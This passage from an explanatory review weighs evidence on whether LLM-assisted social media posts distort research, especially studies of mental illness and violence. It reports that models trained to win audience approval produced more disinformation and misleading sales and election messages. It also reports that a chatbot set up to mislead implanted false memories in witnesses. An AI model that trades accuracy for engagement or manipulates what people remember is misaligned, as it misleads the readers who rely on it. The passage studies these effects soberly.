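In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could weigh up several studies as experts do. They wrote 284 questions based on 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each question compared two treatments on one outcome. The models read the studies behind the review's conclusion and chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

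DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models on this benchmark, MedEvidence, matching the reviewers 62.4% of the time, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study supported the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. Reviewers can reach a conclusion that no single study supports, either because several small, inconclusive trials may show a clear effect together or because the reviewers distrust trials with serious flaws.

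The gap between 92% and 41% is partly circular. The researchers decided whether a study supported the reviewers' answer by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone, so the 92% comes from questions the model had already answered correctly from each study separately. The other models also did better when the studies agreed, so the pattern probably isn't just a product of the method.

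The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", tending to give a more definite answer instead. Prompting them to consider each study's design, population and quality of evidence didn't solve the problem. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable, since the line between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" depends on the reviewers' judgement. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and worked from abstracts for the rest.

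This weakness matters for posts because people often ask a chatbot whether a treatment works, and the answer may be that nobody knows. ChatGPT can also have trouble with a single paper that reports several results. The models in the MedEvidence test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But when Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems in 2026, they still found cases where conflicting evidence was hidden.

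## Whether AI help and competition for attention make posts less accurate

LLMs can make all of the errors described so far, but people make them too, so it isn't obvious that AI help leaves posts about research any worse. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. LLM drafts contain these errors at least as often as the human posts they replace.
2. People and platforms select posts for engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and replies.
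3. Posts with the errors get more engagement.
4. AI help increases the number of posts.
5. People don't catch the errors before they post.

Studies directly comparing LLM drafts with human ones have produced conflicting results. Researchers have also tested how writers behave when they compete for attention. The evidence on what attracts engagement is less complete, and there is hardly any on whether people catch factual errors.

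Selection for engagement matters because popular posts get more views. If a share p of posts is misleading, and a misleading post gets r times as many views as an accurate one, then

misleading share of views = pr / (pr + 1 − p).

Suppose 20% of posts are misleading. If each gets twice as many views as any other post, misleading posts get 33% of all views. This would happen even if nobody used AI, so competition for attention doesn't by itself show that AI is to blame. To make the problem worse, LLMs would have to increase the share of posts that are misleading or make it easier to write misleading posts that spread. An LLM that cut the share of misleading posts to 10% would reduce their share of views to 18%, even if each still got twice as many views.

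### The Science press team's test

SciPak, the press team of the journal *Science*, sends reporters short summaries of new papers every week. The team tested whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could write them. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) reports the conclusion that it "did not meet SciPak's standards".

Eisenstadt, who led the test, explained its design in an episode of the Grammar Girl podcast, *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Over about a year, mostly in 2024, the team's writers nominated around 64 papers they had already summarised. ChatGPT wrote three versions for each paper. One prompt asked for lay language, one for a more precise summary, and one for the team's own structure. The person who had written the human summary then rated ChatGPT's versions from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether they could go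 out to reporters. The average ratings were all between 2 and 3.

These ratings don't measure accuracy, since a dull summary can still be accurate. The writers' comments are more informative. ChatGPT kept calling studies "groundbreaking" until the team told it to stop. It gave little sense of how a study fitted with other research, and when the team asked it to cover two papers together, it wrote about only one. One summary was so inaccurate that the writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper. It did better on review articles, perhaps because their authors had already interpreted the research.

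ChatGPT also repeatedly confused correlation with causation. Eisenstadt gave an example in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, an interview on the science writers' blog The Last Word on Nothing. A study had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT wrote the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds."

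The judges were not neutral, because they were comparing ChatGPT with their own work at a time when people were debating whether LLMs would take writers' jobs. Eisenstadt defended the choice by arguing that someone who hadn't read the paper might not notice that a summary left out the sample size or didn't say the study was in mice. That is a good reason to use expert judges, but it doesn't remove the bias. The writers also nominated some papers for being controversial or full of jargon, so the set was probably harder to summarize than average.

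The models are also old. The test ended at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. The team also hardly changed its prompts. The test supports the conclusion that ChatGPT in 2024 was worse than some of the best press officers in science. Most people who post about a study are not as good as those press officers, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI help would make their posts worse.

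### Writers paid to attract attention

In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) made a more typical comparison and found the opposite. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers through the online marketplace Fiverr, most for about $20, to summarise four studies each from a set of eight on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. For each study, the writers received the abstract, the press release and a link to the paper, and wrote a headline and about three sentences. One group could earn a $5 bonus if a reader could answer questions about the research, another if a reader clicked to learn more, and the third if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

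Coders who didn't know about the bonuses split the 595 summaries into single pieces of information and checked each piece against the materials.

| Average per summary | Bonus for informing | Bonus for clicks | Bonus for shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pieces of information | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pieces that weren't in the materials | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Share of summaries that mentioned the sample | 48% | 39% | 34% |

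Writers who competed for attention made about as many false statements as other writers. Every group averaged 0.35 to 0.39 wrong or incomplete pieces of information per summary, including correlations presented as causes. But writers competing for attention left out details of the research and added material meant to make it feel relevant, such as a promise that "you will learn how to sleep better". The proportion of summaries with unsupported conclusions, such as advice to change one's diet because of a correlation, also rose from 29% to about 41% when they were written to get shares, though this increase was only marginally significant.

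Omissions like these misled some readers. In a separate experiment, readers of the informative summaries answered 57% of questions about the research correctly, while readers of the other summaries scored about 6 percentage points lower. The biggest drop, from 51% to 38%, was on questions about who or what the researchers had studied. Readers of the attention-seeking summaries were also slightly more likely to wrongly think that the sample represented the US population.

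Readers clicked on 20% of the informative summaries, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written for shares. People who clicked got the abstract and press release and learned much more. When they are included, the loss in correct answers falls from 5.5 to 2.8 percentage points for summaries written for clicks, but only from 6.8 to 6.2 points for those written for shares. In a real feed, even fewer people would probably click.

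Even among readers of the informative summaries, between 50% and 72% wrongly thought that doctors officially recommended the diets and rocking beds in the studies. Competition for attention therefore seems to have worsened a problem that was already large.

Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5 write 360 summaries from the same materials. When prompted to inform readers, GPT-3.5 averaged 5.2 accurate pieces of information out of 5.4 per summary, compared with 4.3 out of 5.5 for the freelancers. Its summaries averaged 0.15 wrong or incomplete pieces, against 0.35 for the freelancers, and added almost nothing from outside the materials. When prompted to attract attention, GPT-3.5 also left out details, but fewer than the freelancers did, and it didn't replace them with outside material.

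This is the best direct evidence against the claim that LLM drafts contain errors at least as often as the human writing they replace. However, the coders checked summaries against the materials, including the press release, so a summary that repeated an exaggerated press release would have counted as accurate. The freelancers also earned only about $5 per summary before any bonus, so they had little reason to spend long on each one. This result conflicts less with the *Science* test than it appears to, because an LLM could easily be worse than a specialist press officer and better than a hurried freelancer.

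### A tool for promoting papers

*AutoPR* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on writing social media posts about papers. Its benchmark, PRBench, pairs 512 papers with posts that people wrote about them on X or RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. All the papers come from computer science fields related to AI, so none of the posts had to describe patients or a health risk.

They score a post on fidelity, engagement and how well it suits the platform. Fidelity is the average of two scores. One covers how the post presents the paper's authors and title, and the other is a factual checklist. To make the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a list of the paper's key facts, an expert corrects it, and three more experts weight each fact from 1 to 5. An LLM then marks how well the post conveys each fact, from 0 to 1:

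checklist score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

For the invented sleep study, the list might consist of the higher number of assaults among poor sleepers (weight 5), the 6% and 4% risks (weight 4) and the fact that every participant had depression (weight 3). A post that gave the first two in full and left out the third would score 9/12, or 75%. If the writer added "so treating insomnia will prevent violence", the score would probably still be 75%, because no item covers that claim. The checklist is therefore much better at detecting missing facts than exaggeration.

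The authors-and-title half of the fidelity score doesn't measure only accuracy either. Under its instructions, an engaging and accurate summary of the topic gets top marks, while a post that uses the paper's exact title gets only 3 out of 5.

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of producing posts. In the first, they gave a model the opening 80,000 characters of a paper and asked for a post promoting it. In the second, they used PRAgent, their own system, which splits the job into steps such as summarising the paper, choosing figures and adapting the text to the platform. The table gives checklist scores out of 100 on a subset of 128 papers.

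| Model | Simple prompt | PRAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 62 | 84 |

The simple-prompt scores are low partly because a short post can't include every key fact, and human posts would lose points for the same reason. In 512 posts by one of the better models, more than 92% of the errors involved numbers, methods or technical terms that the model had left out or misstated. This fits the earlier evidence that LLMs tend to drop effect sizes before they drop advice.

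PRAgent's higher scores suggest that a post can become more complete and more appealing at the same time. However, its prompts encourage overstatement, which the checklist could easily miss. They tell the model to sound "confident & direct" and to write "The method validates..." instead of "The method seems to validate...". In a post about a health study, that instruction would remove hedges that readers need.

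In a ten-day trial on RedNote, two new accounts posted about the same ten papers at the same times. One account used posts from PRAgent and the other used posts from the simple prompt.

| | Simple prompt | PRAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 1,178 | 5,059 |
| Likes | 42 | 226 |
| Likes per 100 views | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The 438% increase in likes came mostly from the extra views. Likes per view rose by only about a quarter. The images may explain many of the extra views, because the simple-prompt posts all used a screenshot of the paper's first page, while PRAgent's posts used figures from inside the paper. GPT-5 wrote the posts for both accounts, so the trial didn't compare AI-written posts with human-written ones. It also didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the popular posts were more or less faithful to the papers.

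### Training an LLM to please an audience

Serra-Garcia and Chen et al. changed the instructions or rewards for writers. Developers could go further and train a model on the posts its audience prefers. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers who said which post they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

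GPT-4o checked the new posts for disinformation, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

| Posts with disinformation | Before training | Trained on winning posts | Also trained on comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Audiences preferred the trained versions of both models, but disinformation rose for Qwen and fell for Llama. The abstract includes only the Qwen result: "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation". The 7.5% means the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one instead of 50%. The 188.6% is a relative increase from a very low baseline, and the absolute increase was about 3 percentage points.

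The paper also gives a 71% average increase in disinformation on social media, calculated by averaging the percentage changes. Averaging the rates themselves, across both models and both kinds of training, gives a rise from 4.7% to only 5.2%.

El and Zou's other two tasks better support their wider claim that training for approval can make a model less honest. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in election messages rose for both models. For social media, conflicting results from two small models are not enough to establish a general effect. The readers were also simulated, and the posts were about news articles instead of studies. The disinformation test seems best suited to catching invented details, so it may have missed posts that dropped a hedge or described a population vaguely.

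### Do the errors attract attention?

Serra-Garcia's results suggest that leaving things out can attract clicks. Summaries that scored higher on accuracy taught readers more but got fewer clicks, perhaps because readers who had already learned the result had less reason to click. The studies of Alzheimer's research in mice fit this pattern, since papers that didn't mention mice in the title got about twice as many tweets. Neither result is about causal claims or overconfidence. In the studies by Sumner's group, exaggerated press releases did not get more news coverage.

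There is even some evidence that expressing uncertainty attracts replies. For *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X*, Soufan (2026) collected 2,258 English posts about US interest rates, inflation and politics from three days in April 2026. Posts with wording that expressed uncertainty got 82% more replies on average, but only 3% more likes. The difference in replies was about 13% in a model that reduced the influence of very popular posts and adjusted for topic, length and links.

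Soufan's word list counted questions as uncertain, and people tend to reply to questions. "Does poor sleep make people violent?" would count as uncertain, although it could spread the same wrong belief as a direct statement. Soufan also didn't check the list against human judgement, and none of the posts were about health research. The result is still a reason to doubt that a writer has to remove every "may" to get a response.

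There is direct evidence that posts get more engagement when they leave out details, but little for the other errors. Some of those may well increase engagement too, since "terrifying" posts about ChatGPT and the brain spread widely, but that doesn't show how widely cautious posts about the same study would have spread.

### More posts, and who checks them

AI help seems to make people post more. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) put 680 people from a representative US sample into discussion groups of five on a realistic platform. Some groups had no AI help, while others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on draft comments or suggested replies. Some of the tools increased engagement and the amount people wrote, but made the discussion seem lower in quality and less authentic. These were ordinary discussions,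 and their perceived quality is not a measure of accuracy.

That experiment is better evidence of whether AI help increases the number of posts than the share of posts an AI detector flags. If 30% of LinkedIn posts are AI-generated, people might have written most of them without AI. More posts also don't mean that readers see more misleading ones, because someone who scrolls past 50 posts a day will still see about 50 if the number available doubles. The platform will have more posts to choose from, which increases the competition for attention.

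AI posts may do well in that competition. Chen and colleagues showed people pairs of posts about the same paper, and the people preferred PRAgent's post 65% of the time and the human one 12% of the time, with the rest ties. *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* (2025) reports that consumers preferred GPT-4's posts to human ones in an experiment that followed an analysis of tweets by large US companies. Trained public relations professionals couldn't match GPT-4 even when the researchers paid them for good results. If AI posts about research have the same advantage, both their errors and their accurate claims will reach more people.

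The premise that people don't catch the errors has the least evidence. A good test would give people AI drafts with known distortions and count how many they fixed before posting. The closest evidence is a comment from Eisenstadt, who told The Last Word on Nothing that an editor might not spot the mistake in the schizophrenia headline without reading the whole study, including the methods. If an editor might miss it, someone who asked a chatbot for a post because they didn't have time to read the paper probably would too. But this is one person's judgement about one headline, and some users surely check their drafts carefully.

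### The case for AI help

Before AI help was common, about two-thirds of tweets made a finding more general than the paper did. Serra-Garcia also looked at real tweets about the eight studies in the experiment and found that only 31% accurately conveyed something from the research materials, compared with 60% of news headlines. Most of the other tweets said things about the topic that didn't come from the materials. Even a mediocre LLM could improve on that by sticking closely to the abstract.

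People can also use LLMs to make posts more accurate, not just catchier. An LLM can compare a draft with the paper, which few people have time to do, although it won't catch every error. If a chatbot leaves a study's sample size out of a post, it can add it back when someone asks.

Most of these tests also used models that companies have since replaced. GPT-3.5 was old when Serra-Garcia's paper came out, and El and Zou's models were far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots. Newer models are probably better at finding and repeating facts, but they may not exaggerate less. The systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested in 2026 still often produced claims stronger than their sources supported. The age of the models weakens the evidence on both sides, including GPT-3.5's good result and ChatGPT's poor ratings at *Science*.

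Whether AI help makes a post less accurate depends a lot on who would have written it otherwise. A press office that replaces a specialist with a chatbot and doesn't check its output will probably publish more errors. Someone who would have tweeted about a study after reading only the headline may post something more accurate by giving a chatbot the abstract, as long as they don't ask it to make the post go viral.

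## Effects on what the public believes about mental illness and violence

Many people expected people with schizophrenia to be violent long before AI could write social media posts. In a 1996 US survey, researchers gave 1,444 people a description of someone with typical symptoms of a disorder, which didn't mention violence, and asked how likely that person was to be violent. According to *Mental illness and violent behavior*, 17% thought violence was likely from someone with minor everyday troubles, 33% from someone with depression and 61% from someone with schizophrenia.

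*Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* reports that the figure was 60% when researchers repeated the question about schizophrenia in 2006. They asked again in 2018, and HealthDay (2019) reports that expectations of violence had generally risen over the 22 years, as had support for forcing people into treatment.

Attitudes to depression have improved more than attitudes to schizophrenia. Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*, used answers from 4,129 adults to track "social distance", an unwillingness to work with, befriend or live near someone. This unwillingness fell for depression between 2006 and 2018 but not for schizophrenia. *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* found a similar gap in Germany, and *Evolution of public beliefs about schizophrenia and attitudes towards those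 afflicted* found a mixed pattern in Austria.

| Country and period | Depression | Schizophrenia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2006–2018 | Social distance fell | No similar fall |
| Germany, 1990–2020 | Social distance changed little | Social distance and fear rose |
| Austria, two decades from 1998 | Not covered | Acceptance rose, but so did the belief that patients are violent |

In Germany, the share of people who saw schizophrenia as lying on a continuum with ordinary experience fell from 26% to 20% between 2011 and 2020, while the share for depression rose from 43% to 46%. The Austrian result shows that fear and rejection don't always move together. National averages also hide differences between groups. *Mental Illness Stigma in Black, Latina/o, and Asian Americans* found that all three groups wanted more distance from people with depression than the US public did, but Black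 and Latino participants wanted less distance from people with schizophrenia.

The US figures stop in 2018 and the German ones in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so AI-assisted posts can't have caused any of these changes. Such posts could only strengthen or weaken beliefs that were already common.

It is hard to say exactly how wrong the beliefs are, because the survey question didn't define violence or give a period. In the studies that Fazel and colleagues combined, about one in ten people with psychosis had been violent, which is far from "likely", but that figure and the 60% don't measure the same thing. A person can also know that a group has a higher risk than average but misjudge how much violence it accounts for.

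### The share of violence attributable to mental illness

A rare condition can multiply a person's risk of violence and still explain very little of a country's violence. Suppose that 1% of adults have an invented condition, and that 5% of them are violent in a year, compared with 1% of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 adults, the numbers would be:

| | Adults | Violent in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
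| With the condition | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Without it | 99,000 | 990 (1%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,040 |

If the 1,000 people had the same risk as everyone else, 10 of them would be violent instead of 50. The other 40 are the excess, and 40 out of 1,040 is about 4%. Epidemiologists call this the population attributable fraction. The general formula is

attributable share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)),

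where p is the share of people with the condition and RR is the relative risk. Here that gives 0.01 × 4 / (1 + 0.01 × 4) = 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%.

The formula assumes that the condition causes the whole excess, so that curing it would bring these people's risk down to everyone else's, which may be false. Suppose more of them drink heavily, and 2.5% would therefore have been violent even without the condition. That accounts for 25 of the 50, leaving an attributable share of 25/1,040, or 2.4%. If drinking explained the whole excess, the share would be zero.

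The attributable share also differs from the share of violence that people with the condition commit. In the invented city, they are 50 of the 1,040 violent people, or 4.8%. Multiplying this figure by (RR − 1)/RR, which is 4/5 here, gives the attributable share.

Published estimates are mostly below 10%:

| Estimate | Illnesses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US figure widely quoted in the news | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depression | 4% attributable |
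| Six studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues | Schizophrenia and other psychoses | 3.2% to 9.9% attributable |
| England and Wales, 2015–16 | Severe mental illness | 5.3% committed |

The last row comes from *The economic impact of violence perpetration in severe mental illness*, which estimated that people with severe mental illness committed 240,400 of 4.5 million violent incidents, or about 5.3% (95% confidence interval about 2.7% to 10%). If the illness caused all of their excess risk, the share attributable to it would be 4.2% with a relative risk of 5 and about 2.7% with a relative risk of 2. A post that cited this study to say "mental illness causes 5% of violence" would therefore be wrong about the cause, and its figure would probably be too high.

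The US figure is also easy to get wrong. Route Fifty's *People With Mental Illnesses Aren't More Violent* (2019) reported that the "crime rate" would fall by only 4% without the violence attributed to these three illnesses. But the 4% is a share of violence, and most crime is nonviolent, such as theft, so the overall crime rate would fall by less.

The same data on homicide can give very different impressions. In the five studies of homicide that Fazel and colleagues combined, 0.3% of people with psychosis had killed someone, compared with 0.02% of the general population, and the average odds ratio was 19.5. People with psychosis accounted for 261 of the 3,260 homicides, or 8%. "Psychosis raises the odds of homicide 20-fold" and "99.7% of people with psychosis have never killed anyone" both come from these numbers, though the first is also a causal claim.

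The surveys asked how dangerous one person or group was, not what share of violence mental illness explains, so they can't show directly how far the public overestimates that share. Still, someone who thinks most people with schizophrenia are likely to be violent would probably guess that the share is well above 10%.

### Errors in posts about mental health

For AI-assisted posts to worsen public beliefs about mental illness and violence, the posts must contain errors, readers must absorb them, the new beliefs must last, and they must affect how people treat patients, seek help or vote. No study seems to have tested any of the last three steps with an AI-assisted post on this topic, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of text.

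Plenty of evidence shows that mental health content contains errors. *Quality, reliability and misinformation in mental health and neurodivergence content* (Carter, Gracey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 audits covering 5,057 social media posts. In the 17 audits that reported it, the share of posts containing misinformation ranged from 0% to 56.9%. The thesis version of the review (Carter, 2025) gives an average of 26.4%, with 35% for TikTok and 22% for YouTube.

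The audits behind these averages counted very different things. Some counted any claim without scientific support, whereas two counted posts that promoted anorexia. Only five of the 27 looked at TikTok. National Elf Service's *Scrolling for answers*, an independent critique, also notes that a second reviewer screened only a quarter of the papers, so the review could have missed some.

The maximum of 56.9% comes from 65 YouTube videos about claustrophobia in MRI scanners. The University of East Anglia, where the researchers work, publicised the review of mental health misinformation with the phrase "as high as 56 per cent". Euronews (2026) made it sound as if over half of all such posts were wrong, although its article also mentioned the 0%.

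The audit closest to violence research dates from 2015 and covered 685 tweets about schizophrenia. It classed 18.8% of them as medically inappropriate. The share was 6.6% among tweets with the word "schizophrenia" and 30.1% among those with "schizophrenic", which people often use as an insult or a metaphor. The audit has no separate count of claims about violence.

More recent audits have also had mixed results. *Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok* rated more than half of 177 videos as incorrect or overgeneralised, including every video on narcissism. In *Child and Adolescent Mental Health Misinformation on TikTok*, Testart Aguirre, Ilies and Hudon (2026) found misinformation in only 21 of 122 videos (17.2%). In *Content, Engagement, and Information Quality of Borderline Personality Disorder Videos on TikTok*, Evoy, Poirier and colleagues (2026) found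 misinformation in 24.7% of videos that explained the disorder and 29.2% of those about diagnosis.

The last two papers came out in October 2026, but both used subsets of the same collection of 1,000 TikToks posted between 2016 and June 2024. They therefore provide little evidence about how AI has affected the platform since then, and their findings aren't independent of each other.

Most of these videos also don't report research. Testart Aguirre and colleagues found that only 9 of the 122 referred to an outside scientific source. A video that lists the wrong symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) is inaccurate, but it doesn't distort a study. The audits are good evidence that people see a lot of unreliable mental health content, but weak evidence about how often posts misreport studies of violence.

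Errors don't seem to put viewers off. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* (Rainer and Beyens, 2026) scored 210 videos from 0 to 4 on how well they matched the diagnostic criteria for depression. The average was 1.21, partly because short videos leave symptoms out. The score didn't predict likes, comments, saves or shares, but personal stories, emotional appeals and background music did.

TikTok also shows more of this material to people who watch it. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi set up 30 new accounts and had LLM-guided agents use them for a week. When the agents engaged with mental health videos, such videos soon made up about 45% of each day's recommendations.

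#### Has anyone separated AI-made content?

In 2026, the marketing agency Hallam checked 1,198 top TikTok search results for signs of AI use, such as synthetic voices, odd images and repetitive scripts. It didn't check whether the videos were accurate. In *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, it reports finding such signs in 18% of the videos for "mental health tips" and 84% of those for "health tips". People can write repetitive scripts too, and a careful writer can use AI without leaving visible signs, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

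TikTok objected that the findings came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests", according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. The agency's interests are a fair reason for caution, but TikTok has commercial interests too.

Hallam's report presents its 84% figure alongside a Guardian finding that 52% of top mental health tips on TikTok contained misinformation. The Express Tribune's *More than half of top 100 TikTok mental health videos contain misinformation* (2025) describes the Guardian's investigation of 100 videos. The Guardian's experts judged the accuracy of one set of videos and Hallam judged AI use in another, so the two figures can't show that the AI-made videos are the inaccurate ones.

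Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has found accounts on which AI-generated doctors give false health advice, generally without an AI label. The fact-checkers searched specifically for such accounts, so their findings don't show how common these accounts are. No audit seems to have compared the accuracy of AI-made and human-made posts about mental health.

### What readers absorb

The best experiment on beliefs about mental illness and violence used news stories. In *Effects of News Media Messages About Mass Shootings*, McGinty and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,797 members of a national US panel to read one of three stories or no story. All three stories described the same mass shooting by a person with a history of serious mental illness. One added a proposal to keep guns from people with serious mental illness, and another a proposal to ban large-capacity magazines.

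Among the people who read no story, 40% thought that people with serious mental illness were likely to be far more dangerous than the general population. Thirty-six per cent were unwilling to work closely with such a person, and 30% didn't want one as a neighbour. Each of the three stories made readers less willing to work with or live near someone with a serious mental illness. The story that covered only the shooting also increased the belief that such people are dangerous. Adding a gun proposal didn't make attitudes worse, although some mental health advocates had worried that it would.

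The stories contained none of the errors this reference describes, but readers still generalised from one man's crime to millions of people. A post that leads with a frightening case may therefore mislead readers even if its verbs and labels are correct. The experiment can't show whether a false statistic would have a larger or smaller effect, because none of the participants read one.

A smaller experiment fits this result. *News Content About Mass Shootings and Attitudes Toward Mental Illness* randomly assigned 293 college students to read one of five articles, four of them about mass shootings. The groups differed in how dangerous they thought people with mental illness were and how much distance they wanted from them, but not in their views on insurance and treatment.

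Experiments with AI have looked at subjects other than mental illness and violence. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Three groups then answered questions, five of them misleading, from an LLM chatbot, a scripted chatbot or a survey. A control group got no misleading questions. The LLM chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, the number in the LLM group hadn't fallen.

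The researchers set up the chatbot to mislead participants in conversation, and it changed their memories of something they had seen. Someone who reads a post about schizophrenia usually hasn't seen the data and has no memory of it to distort, so the main risk is a false first impression. The experiment is a reason to worry about AI text that sounds helpful, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much a misleading post changes beliefs.

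Distrust of AI may not protect readers either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people used AI summaries and user reviews to make decisions, and mostly said they preferred the reviews. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it as more influential, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. An "AI-generated" label could therefore make readers more sceptical of a post without reducing its influence on them.

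Evidence from real feeds is only correlational. In *A double-edged hashtag*, Mikami (2025) asked 843 students how often they watched TikToks about ADHD. Those who watched more gave higher estimates of how common ADHD is, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and whether the students had a diagnosis. Their beliefs may also have affected what they watched.

### Do the beliefs last?

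McGinty and colleagues measured attitudes straight after people read the stories, so the effects could have faded within days. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of a given position. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained.

A post is more like the static messages in the same research, which participants read without discussion. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than its static messages, a difference of 2.94 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. If this effect faded at the same rate as that of the conversations, about 3 points would remain after a month, but the researchers followed up only the conversations. The messages were also written to persuade, whereas most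 posts about research are not.

Gradual exposure may change opinions much less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on an economic policy when they raised the subject. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. One conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

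This is the best reason to expect a small effect from posts that people scroll past. Background exposure to a claim is closer to how people use a feed than a debate with a chatbot is. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants already had a view on the policy, while many readers have never thought about a topic like personality disorders and assault. People may also see dozens of posts about violence in a day after a mass shooting, and McGinty and colleagues found an effect from a single story.

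The long-run surveys are consistent with the stealth experiment. Between 1996 and 2006 Americans saw a great deal of news about violent crime, yet the share who expected violence from a person with schizophrenia hardly changed. One badly worded post is unlikely to shift such stable beliefs much. But a false post also goes unchallenged more easily when it repeats what most readers already think.

### Stigma, help-seeking and policy

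In 1990, two people with schizophrenia attacked German politicians, and the attacks received heavy news coverage. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* describes a study in which the public's desire for distance from people with schizophrenia rose after the attacks. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to see the news, but the timing makes the coverage a plausible cause.

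Policy can change too. After a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, New York passed a law that requires medical staff to report patients they think are likely to harm themselves or others. In 2019, after further shootings, the Trump administration considered a proposal to monitor people with mental illness, according to Indiana University's press release on Newswise. If the US estimate of 4% is right, even a policy that removed all of the extra risk would leave about 96% of violence untouched. (Gun restrictions could still be worthwhile as a way to prevent suicide.)

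In the experiment by McGinty and colleagues, the story that only described the shooting raised support both for restricting guns for people with serious mental illness and for banning large-capacity magazines. The story that proposed the gun restriction didn't raise support for it, perhaps because 71% of people already supported it without reading a story. Misleading posts may have little effect on a policy that is already so popular.

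Campaigners don't need to frighten people to win support for mental health services. Some advocates see a benefit in talking about violence, because frightened voters might pay for better care. *Communicating about Mental Illness and Violence* (McGinty, 2017) tested this idea with 1,326 people. Stories about violence made people more willing to pay taxes for mental health services, but so did stories about the barriers patients face in getting treatment, and only the stories about violence increased stigma.

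Evidence on help-seeking is the weakest. Researchers have linked negative public attitudes to low treatment rates, and people who think a diagnosis would mark them as dangerous might avoid seeing a doctor. But other factors could explain the link, such as a shortage of clinics in places with more stigma. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who read posts about mental illness and violence become less likely to seek treatment.

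### Do LLMs express stigma themselves?

An LLM could add stigma to a post even if the source had none. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of people, much like those in the US surveys, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person and how likely the person was to be violent. The models expressed stigma, more towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Larger and newer models did so too.

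The pattern resembles the one in public surveys, which isn't surprising for models trained on what people write. The question about violence is a poor measure of prejudice on its own, because a model that rates violence as more likely in schizophrenia than in depression could be repeating a stereotype or reporting a real difference in average risk. Unwillingness to work with someone with a mental illness is clearer evidence of stigma.

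The researchers studied GPT-4o and other models as therapists, not as writers, and models from late 2026 may answer differently. A researcher could test whether the stigma gets into posts by giving a model two versions of the same abstract, one about people with schizophrenia and one about people with diabetes, and comparing how often the drafts add claims of danger that aren't in the source.

### Denying any link

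Writers who want to reduce stigma sometimes make the opposite error and post that mental illness has nothing to do with violence. Route Fifty's headline reads that people with mental illnesses "aren't more violent". The meta-analyses of schizophrenia contradict this for at least one illness, since they found higher average odds of violence even among people who didn't misuse drugs or alcohol.

The headline also conflicts with the 4% in the article below it, a figure that is possible only if people with these illnesses have a higher risk of violence than others. If their risk were the same, the relative risk would be 1, and p(RR − 1) would be zero however common the illnesses were.

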